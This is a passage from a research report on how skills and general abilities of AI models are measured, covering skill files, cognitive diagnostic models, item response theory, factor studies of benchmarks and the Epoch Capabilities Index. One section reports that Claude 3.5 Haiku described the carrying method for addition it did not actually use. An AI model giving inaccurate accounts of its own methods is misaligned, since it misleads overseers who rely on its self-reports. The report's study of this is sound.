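When agents wrote their own skill files before starting, their pass rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than without files, in all three combinations tested. The drop doesn't prove that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, because some agents never found the files they had written, and others put effort they needed for the task into writing the files.

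Cheng and colleagues ran the same 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses and found average gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same files helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Many of these reversals could be due to chance, because each condition again had only three runs. If an agent passes a task half the time and the file makes no difference, three runs with the file will produce more passes than three runs without it about 34 percent of the time, and fewer passes equally often.

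One reversal is harder to dismiss. Running in the Codex harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed an exam-scheduling task in all three runs without the files, but ran out of time in all three with them. The files recommended integer programming, an exact optimisation method. In one run, the agent left terms out of its formula, corrected the omission, and then kept debugging until time ran out. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same files. Its solver also failed in one run, but it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed. Li and colleagues independently found that this task was one of the two their files hurt most.

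In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) gave four models public skill files that matched their web development projects, and average success fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points. To separate the effect of the files' content from that of a longer prompt, they also tried irrelevant files of nearly the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4, an irrelevant file lowered success by 3.3 points, most of the 4.2-point drop from a relevant one. For GPT-5.1, length hardly mattered, and the content seemed to cause the drop. Li and colleagues did not run this control. But if a longer prompt mostly hurts performance, the content of their files must have helped even more than the totals suggest.

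The most likely reason for the conflicting results is that models already know web development well. In *SkillsBench*, too, the gains were smallest in mathematics (10 points) and software engineering (12 points), and largest in natural science (29 points). *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a study of 49 software tasks in which skill files changed how agents behaved but barely affected their pass rate.

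### Whether the skill belongs to the model or the file

Skill files seem to work mainly by supplying procedures. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without skill files and labelled what had changed in a sample. The file's main effect was to keep the agent to a reliable sequence of steps in 65.7 percent of the skill-file cases, and to supply missing facts in only 4.5 percent. Since a skill consists of a procedure, one might say that an agent with the right file has the skill.

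In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) disagree, and argue that a model that follows instructions in its prompt is "executing skills, not learning them". In Fitts and Posner's terms, the agent never leaves the cognitive stage. It rereads the instructions in every session, and without them it is no better at the task than before. But the instruction file can't do the task without a model, and the exam-scheduling example suggests that some models are much better than others at following and adapting the same instructions.

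The success therefore belongs to the model, harness and file together, and is best described as a capability the system has when the file is available. For many purposes, that capability is the right thing to test. Ackerman notes that a dentist who had to find cavities without X-rays might need an entirely new set of skills, and testing an agent without files it will always have at work is similarly irrelevant. But to find out whether the model itself has the skill, the tester has to remove the file.

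Lu and colleagues built a training method around this test. Their model started with a full set of skill files in its prompt. At regular intervals, they compared its accuracy with and without each file and dropped the files that no longer helped. They also gradually lowered the maximum number of files to zero. They then tested the model without files on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With 3 billion parameters, it completed 87.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 78.2 percent for a similar model trained without skill files and 82.4 percent for a rival that still had files during the test. With 7 billion parameters, their model and the rival both completed about 90 percent.

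This is a fair counterpart to Anderson's knowledge compilation, because the model began by reading a procedure and ended by carrying it out unaided. *SkillScaffold* (2026) reports even larger changes from a related method. On tasks where files had helped early in training, success without files later rose by 29.6 points in ALFWorld and 65 points in ScienceWorld, a game of simulated experiments. But the model had practised on those same tasks, so some of the gain may come from remembering them, and practice without files might also have produced some of it.

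### Diagnosing skills from answers

A tester usually has only a set of right and wrong answers and wants to know which skills the test-taker lacks. Psychologists who design educational tests use cognitive diagnostic models for this. The tester first draws up a table, known as a Q-matrix, of the skills each item requires. The model assumes that each test-taker either has or lacks each skill.

The best-known version is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that an item requires all of its listed skills. Two probabilities allow for noise. The slip is the chance that somebody with all the skills still gets the item wrong, and the guess is the chance that somebody without them gets it right:

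P(correct) = 1 − slip, with every skill the item needs
P(correct) = guess, otherwise

Suppose that 47 + 38 needs digit addition (adding single digits, such as 7 and 8) and carrying, whereas 42 + 35 needs only digit addition. With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, the chances of a correct answer are:

| Item | Skills needed | Has neither | Has carrying only | Has digit addition only | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
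| 42 + 35 | Digit addition | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 47 + 38 | Digit addition and carrying | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The tester can now infer the test-taker's skills from the answers. If the four combinations of skills are equally likely at the start, one correct answer to 47 + 38 raises the probability that the test-taker has both skills from 25 to 60 percent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2). Correct answers to three such sums raise it to 97 percent. If the test-taker gets 42 + 35 right but 47 + 38 wrong, they most likely can add digits but not carry, with a probability of 64 percent.

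The table also shows that somebody with neither skill is as likely to get each item right as somebody who can only carry, so no number of similar sums would tell them apart. The tester would need an item that requires only carrying, such as asking what to write and what to carry when a column adds up to 15.

A related model, DINO, replaces "and" with "or", so that any one of the listed skills is enough. Both models treat a skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks, which makes the results easy to act on but hides differences in level. Ackerman raises the same objection to licensing exams, which can identify competent practitioners but can't show which of two is more expert. Item response theory avoids this problem by placing test-takers on a continuous scale. Most of the recent psychometric work on AI that Jo and Wilson cite uses it.

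Jo and Wilson include cognitive diagnosis among the theories that could be adapted to language models. They add a term for the effect of an item's wording, because cognitive diagnosis models assume that errors are random once the skills are known. A language model may get 47 + 38 right in numerals but repeatedly get it wrong in one phrasing. Such an error is systematic, so it isn't a slip in the DINA sense. When wording has this effect, three correct answers to identically worded sums are weaker evidence than the 97 percent implies.

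### Adding without carrying

Another difficulty is that people fill in the Q-matrix according to how they would solve the items, but a network may use a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. They broke the model's internal activity into interpretable components, mapped how these influenced one another, and altered some of them to check the map.

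The model worked along parallel paths instead of carrying. One path estimated the sum, while another found its last digit, like a lookup table. One component of the last-digit path, for example, responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and made answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the estimate and the last digit gave 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

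The same method would work for 47 + 38. Any estimate between 80 and 90, combined with a last digit of 5, gives 85. This counts as a skill, since it is a learned procedure that does the task well, but it isn't the skill in the Q-matrix. A tester using the table above would see correct answers and wrongly conclude that the model had mastered carrying. Both methods get simple sums right, so to tell them apart the tester would need to alter the problems, for example by using much longer sums, or look inside the model.

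The model explained a correct way to add, but it had used a different method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about which procedure it uses. People may show the same mismatch, as when an adult who adds automatically recites the school rule when asked.

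The tracing covers one small model that answers immediately, and it recovers only part of the computation. A model that writes out its working first could carry digit by digit in the text. It would then be using the schoolbook procedure, even if it took shortcuts to work out each digit.

### Defining a concept and using it

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add numbers but incorrectly described how it did so. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite failure, in which a model explains a concept correctly but can't use it.

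Mancoridis and colleagues start by asking why exams work on people. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. For example, a child who never carries will answer 75 to 47 + 38 and 33 to 26 + 17, so a few sums are enough to expose the mistake. They use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. An interpretation f marks every possible example of the concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation f a person might hold that matches f* on the set matches it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if its f matches f* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. If models can misunderstand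 concepts in ways that people don't, exams designed for people may not be valid tests of models.

The experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The classification rate is on a scale where 1 means guessing, so 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on about 27 percent of the yes-or-no questions. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

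Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified it as one or the other. The two answers conflicted about 11 percent of the time on average, ranging from under 2 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, also had a low rate, 2 percent. But it was no better than the other models at using the concepts overall, so consistency didn't guarantee correct use.

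Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a sign that a person can use the concept. This assumption is open to doubt, since trainee barbers can describe a haircut they can't yet give. The researchers acknowledge that one definition may be too little, but when they added correct classifications to the keystone, the models' later results improved only modestly. They also give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But they didn't set people the same tasks, so nobody knows how large the gap between defining and using a concept would be in people.

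The standard for understanding is also strict. In the analysis with larger keystones, a model had to answer ten further questions correctly to count as understanding a concept. A person who has the skill but answers 10 percent of questions wrong would pass only 35 percent of the time. Some tasks also require skills besides understanding the concept. Completing a rhyming poem requires a sense of how words sound, which a model trained on text can learn only indirectly, so a model may understand what ABAB means but fail to rhyme because it lacks that skill.

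These objections weaken the claim that the models misunderstood concepts in ways no human could, but the gap between defining a concept and using it remains. For these models, a correct definition was weak evidence of skill, and success at one kind of use did not reliably predict success at another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rate was 0.49 for classifying examples but 0.23 for generating them. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so these results do not show how large the gap is in current systems.

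## What an ability is and how it is inferred

Success at one task often predicts little about success at the next. As shown earlier, a model can define a concept and still fail to use it. An ability, as defined above, should predict performance better, but psychologists have to infer it from patterns in test scores. They mainly use two statistical tools, item response theory and factor analysis, which AI researchers now also use.

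### Ability as a threshold of difficulty

In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John B. Carroll defined an ability as the variation between individuals in how difficult a task they can just manage, within a defined class of tasks and under favourable conditions. "Just manage" usually means succeeding half the time. If one child gets half of three-digit additions right and another gets half of six-digit additions right, the second child has more of whatever ability addition requires.

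The tester can make the class of tasks as narrow or as wide as they like. If it contains only column addition, the threshold measures how good someone is at one skill. The class would have to be much wider for the threshold to measure quantitative reasoning.

A threshold is informative only if success falls steadily as tasks get harder. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* separates two properties that a threshold combines. The first is the level of difficulty an agent reaches on average. The second is generality, which is high if the agent can do nearly everything up to some level and low if it solves some very hard tasks but fails trivial ones. Researchers who assume that success falls with difficulty have already assumed some generality, so their reasoning is partly circular if they then infer a general ability. The assumption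 is fairly safe for people, but a language model might add six-digit numbers correctly and still miss some two-digit sums.

### Item response theory

Item response theory turns Carroll's threshold into a formula for the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the slope, which controls how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 0.73 chance of success, one at that difficulty has a 0.50 chance, and one a unit below has a 0.27 chance. With a slope of 3, these chances are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, so the item separates test-takers near its difficulty much better.

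The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate ability from answers. Suppose that 3 + 5, 47 + 38 and 4,786 + 3,859 have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a slope of 1, and that someone gets two of the three right. When the slopes are equal, the best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. At θ = 0.8, the chances of answering each item correctly are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2. If the same person then took three harder items, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, their expected score would be only about 0.8 out of 3. Their raw score would fall, but the estimate of their ability should stay roughly the same, and this is how testers compare people who sat different exams. An estimate from only three items is very rough, though, with a standard error of about 1.3 units.

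This example took the difficulties as given. In practice, the tester estimates them from the same answers as the abilities, so an item counts as difficult if the people in the sample tended to get it wrong. Only the difference between θ and b affects the formula, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and so is the size of a unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged.

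### From correlations to a common factor

The simple version of item response theory assumes that one ability underlies all the items. Factor analysis is a way to check how many abilities there are. It builds on the equation given earlier, in which a score equals a baseline, plus a loading times a trait, plus noise. If the trait and the scores are standardized and the noise in different tests is unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

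Suppose a group of people took four tests, and their scores had these correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | Figure puzzles | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| **Vocabulary** | | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| **Figure puzzles** | | | 0.42 |

Arithmetic's correlation with vocabulary (0.56) times its correlation with figure puzzles (0.56), divided by the correlation between vocabulary and figure puzzles (0.49), is 0.64. This is the square of arithmetic's loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.7 for figure puzzles and 0.6 for digit span (repeating a string of digits from memory). A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which averages about 50 percent across the four tests.

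A single factor might not have fitted these data, because its four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. They do so exactly here only because the table was made that way. If vocabulary and figure puzzles had correlated at 0.70, no four loadings would have fitted, and the analyst would have needed a second factor. Real correlations never fit exactly, so analysts measure how close the fit is. They often also use parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data of the same size.

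### The hierarchy of human abilities

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman first described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests in human studies at 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor, known as g, accounting for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in performance.

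A general factor leaves a lot unexplained. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to college students and found several narrower factors, such as number facility and spatial visualisation, as Kyllonen recounts in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD. Later researchers showed that the two findings were compatible, because a test score can depend on a general factor, a narrower factor shared by a group of tests, and something specific to the test. Carroll reanalysed 460 data sets and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and the general factor, g, at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the most widely used framework today, merges his scheme with one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It has about 80 narrow abilities and roughly ten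 broad ones.

Two of the broad abilities are fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the ability to understand and use the knowledge that a culture passes on. They correlate strongly in people, but fluid intelligence peaks at an earlier age. When adding 47 and 38, a pupil who has learned to carry mostly uses what the model calls quantitative knowledge, while someone who knows only single-digit sums and must invent a method relies on fluid reasoning. The same item can therefore measure different abilities in different test-takers.

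In the model, quantitative knowledge means declarative and procedural knowledge of mathematics, so part of what counts as ability there is knowledge and skill in this report's terms. Quantitative knowledge can count as a trait because people who have learned a lot of one kind of mathematics have usually learned a lot of other kinds.

Critics say that the model lists too many abilities with too little evidence for each, and that g often accounts for more of a test's variance than the group factors do. The psychologist Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival model, complained more broadly that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it" (quoted by Kyllonen). For example, a battery without spatial tests will not produce a spatial factor.

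### What a factor reveals about one individual

Some researchers link g to a specific capacity, particularly working memory, but a general factor can also appear when no such capacity exists. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements. Suppose there are 100 independent elements, equally variable, and each test uses a random 50. Two tests would share about 25 elements, and their scores would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. That is close to the average correlation in human data, although the example includes no general ability. In newer network models, abilities strengthen one another as they develop, which also produces positive correlations without a common cause.

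Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden explained in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that factor analysis, which normally describes differences between people at one time, doesn't by itself show how any one person arrives at an answer. That would take further evidence, for example that the same factor structure holds when researchers study individuals one by one.

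Carroll's definition has the same limitation, since it refers to variation between individuals. If every system in a sample added numbers with the same perfect procedure, addition scores wouldn't vary, so no addition factor would appear. Two systems could also have the same score and the same estimated ability but add differently, one by carrying digits and the other by combining an estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, accordingly calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

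These arguments don't make g useless, because an ability in the sense used here has to predict performance but doesn't have to be a mechanism. The arguments do limit where g's predictions apply, since a new kind of AI model could easily be unlike anything in the sample used to estimate the loadings.

### Factor studies of language models

Researchers apply factor analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this with 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of language tests. They found three correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33 percent of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31 percent), and reasoning (17 percent). They call these factors capabilities, but the factors are general traits and so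 count as abilities in this report.

Larger models tended to score higher on all three factors, but models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) scored higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models differ only in one general ability.

The sample was small, however, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the fit was poor. Their second, Bayesian analysis also found three factors, but it used the same models, 17 of which came from OpenAI or Cohere. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of them, InstructGPT davinci-002 and davinci-003, which are successive versions of one model. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.04, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in the reasoning scores. The factor may reflect reasoning or whatever else OpenAI did differently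 when it trained those versions.

Ilić and Gignac used many more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Their 12 tests were meant to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific subjects. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance.

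The four planned abilities did not appear. The statistical model containing them gave impossible results (negative variances), so the researchers settled on a general factor plus a smaller one that combined reading and subject knowledge. The correlations suggest why. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid-reasoning tests, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a test assigned to reading. Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag as domain knowledge and then found that it belonged with their comprehension factor. A benchmark's description is evidently not enough to establish which human ability category it fits.

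The high average correlation is also less remarkable than it looks, because nine of the 12 scores came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the tests were far more reliable than tests given to people, which raises correlations. Ilić and Gignac allowed for some of this, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for verbal tests in people. But school exams may be a better comparison than intelligence tests. Kyllonen reports that students' scores in different subjects of PISA, the OECD's international school assessment, correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. Ilić and Gignac say they may have found "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence.

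Most later studies have found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one in Hugging Face data, along with an extra link between two benchmarks of difficult academic questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten widely used benchmarks, but attributed it partly to a defect in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that there could also be two smaller dimensions, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found weak evidence of one smaller dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported the largest general component, but from a very small sample. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a strong common factor in tests of creativity.

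| Study | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors, with 33, 31 and 17 percent of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor with 65.6 percent, and a smaller one for reading and knowledge |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | One component with about half the variance, and a borderline second |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75 percent |
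| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD, a set of benchmark results | One factor with almost 70 percent, and up to three above chance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | One component with 90 percent |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 domains of creativity | One factor with 81.5 percent |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Several of the studies used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate shared variance from noise, and its results depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60 percent of the variance with five tests but only 51 percent with forty. The percentages also depend on which tests are used. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a programming test barely correlated (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, so including more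 tests like these two would have weakened the general component.

The creativity result illustrates how hard it is to show that a second factor is distinct. *AGC-Bench* statistically removed the influence of fluid reasoning and found that the creativity factor still accounted for 76.8 percent of the remaining variance. It concluded that the factor isn't just fluid reasoning. That seems fair, but fluid reasoning is only one part of general ability, and any measure of it contains error, so some of what remained could still be the general factor that the other studies found.

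### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best-known attempt to turn the general factor into a usable number. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and describes what it measures as "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks", which is again an ability in this report's terms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare old and new models, which researchers rarely test on the same benchmarks because benchmarks quickly become too easy. A model from the middle of the period may have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, and enough of these overlaps link all the models together. The paper fits the item response formula to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It treats each benchmark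 as a single item and uses the model's percentage score in place of the chance of a correct answer.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59 and 72 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so a large jump in ARC-AGI scores can reflect a fairly small gain in the underlying trait.

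The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores everything else relative to them. It holds that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is true in the sense that, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, ten more points always multiply the odds of success by about 2.2. But that follows from the choice of formula, and a different curve would stretch the scale differently. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection and adds that IQ has the same problem, because going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Benchmark difficulty is also relative to how models perform, so a benchmark that people find trivial can rank as very hard.

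The index is based on the assumption that one number is enough, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". To check how much this matters, they compared the predicted and actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71 percent of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's component analysis found a similar second dimension, on which models rank high if they are good at tasks that involve acting through software but bad at vision and mathematics. This dimension is called "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all versions of Claude.

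Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for individual fields, such as mathematics. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales the scores so that they rise at the same overall pace in every field, so they cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

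### Why models' scores rise together

A strong general factor suggests that models have a general ability, but there are at least three less interesting ways to get one.

The simplest explanation for these correlations is that models improve over time. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. Suppose also that the average on both rises by 10 points a year. Among models from five consecutive years, the scores will correlate at 0.89 because later models tend to score higher on both. Height and vocabulary would similarly correlate among children aged 6 to 16, because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but most of the studies above pooled models of different ages and sizes. Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models released years apart inflates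 correlations.

Similarity between the tests is another possible cause. If most benchmarks consist of written, exam-style questions, one factor will dominate whatever the models are like. But this can't be the whole explanation, because scores also correlate between different categories of benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or programming, and still 0.68 between categories.

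The most serious problem is that the models are not independent. Many on Hugging Face's leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals, and even separately trained models learn from much of the same text by similar methods. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their initial sample and got similar results with looser and stricter filters. This suggests that outright copies don't explain the results, but it doesn't rule out the influence of practices that developers share.

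Epoch AI describes two explanations that would fit almost the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. The second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, though they might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely.

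One reply is that human g could be partly contingent as well. Schools teach reading, arithmetic and science to the same children, and a good school or a supportive home probably helps with all of them, yet g still helps predict how people do in education and at work. A general factor in models can help with prediction in the same way. Ho and colleagues tested this using time horizons, which measure how long the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate take people. They related their scores to time horizons in about 60 percent of the models that had both, then checked the result on the rest. The scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in time horizons, against a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. Some of this must be due to time, because both measures rise from year to year, but time affects single benchmarks too.

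Another reply is that the general factor doesn't only measure model size. Among the models Ilić and Gignac tested, parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which leaves about 70 percent of the variance unexplained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because parameter count ignores how much text a model was trained on, and a small model with more training can outperform a larger one.

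The two explanations lead to different predictions about new kinds of task. In the deep world, a model with a high ECI should do well even on a task that no developer has prepared for, but in the contingent world its ECI would be little help in predicting the result. Epoch AI suggests testing this by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

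Experiments on individual models would be better evidence than more correlations. Burnell and colleagues suggested altering models and testing each version on the same benchmarks. If a developer trained a model further on column addition alone, and it also got better at fractions and rates, that would be some evidence of an ability shared by all three. If only its addition improved, the correlation between the three scores in other models would probably be due more to how developers train them.

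## Telling a learned routine from a general ability

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a training experiment of this kind, run on a person in the late 1970s. Faloon, then a student, practised repeating random digits for more than 230 hours, and his digit span rose from 7 to 79.

Psychologists usually treat digit span as a sign of short-term memory capacity, and it correlates with scores on intelligence tests. When researchers tested Faloon on consonants after three months of practice, his span was about 6, which is ordinary, but anyone who saw only his final digit span would have credited him with an astonishing memory.

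### The routine behind the digit span

Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, explained how Faloon did it. An experimenter read out one digit per second, then made the next list a digit longer if he recalled the list correctly and a digit shorter if he made a mistake. The experimenter also asked him what he had been thinking. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, as most people do, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. The next day his span jumped by four standard deviations.

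Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as race times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that couldn't be times, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. After six months he was coding 95 percent of the digits in ways like these. He also sorted the coded groups into clusters of no more than four, which let him recall them in the right order.

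Chase and Ericsson then tested whether the race times were responsible. On day 42 they gave him digits that couldn't form running times, and removed easy patterns such as ascending sequences. His span fell from an average of 15.9 earlier that week to 12.7. A few days later they gave him only digits that could form running times, and it rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

The first fall would probably have been larger if he hadn't adapted during the session. For example, 564 can't be a time because there is no 5:64, but he stored it as 6:04 with a note that he had converted it. He also regrouped the digits until some of them formed times.

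The study covers only one person, but it gives much better evidence of what he had learned than a correlation would. The researchers worked out what the routine should make easy or hard, then changed the items accordingly. A larger short-term memory would have helped with all the lists, and with consonants too. Because of his practice, digit span also no longer measured his short-term memory, though it remained a good test for people who hadn't practised.

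### What practice does to a test

Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, summarised his 1988 theory of why this happens. When people start a new task, those with greater general ability tend to do better, because everyone has to work out what to do. Once they have a routine, reasoning matters less, and differences in performance depend more on how quickly they compare simple symbols and, eventually, on how quickly they can move.

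In one experiment, 65 students learned an air traffic control simulation in which they had to land planes while following six rules about things like weather, runways and fuel. Over three hours of practice, the average time they took to respond to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 to 5.1 seconds, and the spread between students shrank by 77 percent. Their scores on reasoning tests predicted performance moderately well at first and less well later.

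The theory also predicts that reasoning will keep its influence if the task keeps changing, because people can't settle into a routine. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. In *Ackerman (1988)*, a critical summary of the original paper, Hambrick (1998) points out that the influence of general ability declined at very similar rates whether the targets in a search task stayed the same or changed. The decline itself appeared in six of the eight experiments, and it wasn't statistically significant in the air traffic simulation.

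The same test item can measure reasoning the first time a person attempts it and a learned routine the thousandth time. A language model's training data usually contains more two-digit sums than any person sees in a lifetime, so a tester learns almost nothing about the model's reasoning by asking it to add 47 and 38.

Another question is whether practising a routine improves performance on other tasks. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on dissimilar ones far transfer. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) describes an analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The training included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. It produced near transfer but negligible far transfer, which disappeared after adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

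The null result is disputed for music. *Near and far transfer* argued that the original analysis had excluded near-transfer results from some comparisons but not others, then reanalysed data from the same research group and found a significant effect. Schooling is a bigger exception. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. A language model's training resembles years of varied schooling more than practice at one game, so the failure of brain training in people is a poor guide to what models can gain from training.

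### Changing the names and numbers

Researchers test AI systems much as Chase and Ericsson tested Faloon. They alter a familiar problem so that a learned routine should fail but a general ability should still work.

The mildest alteration is to change a problem's surface details. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates whose names and numbers could be varied, and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

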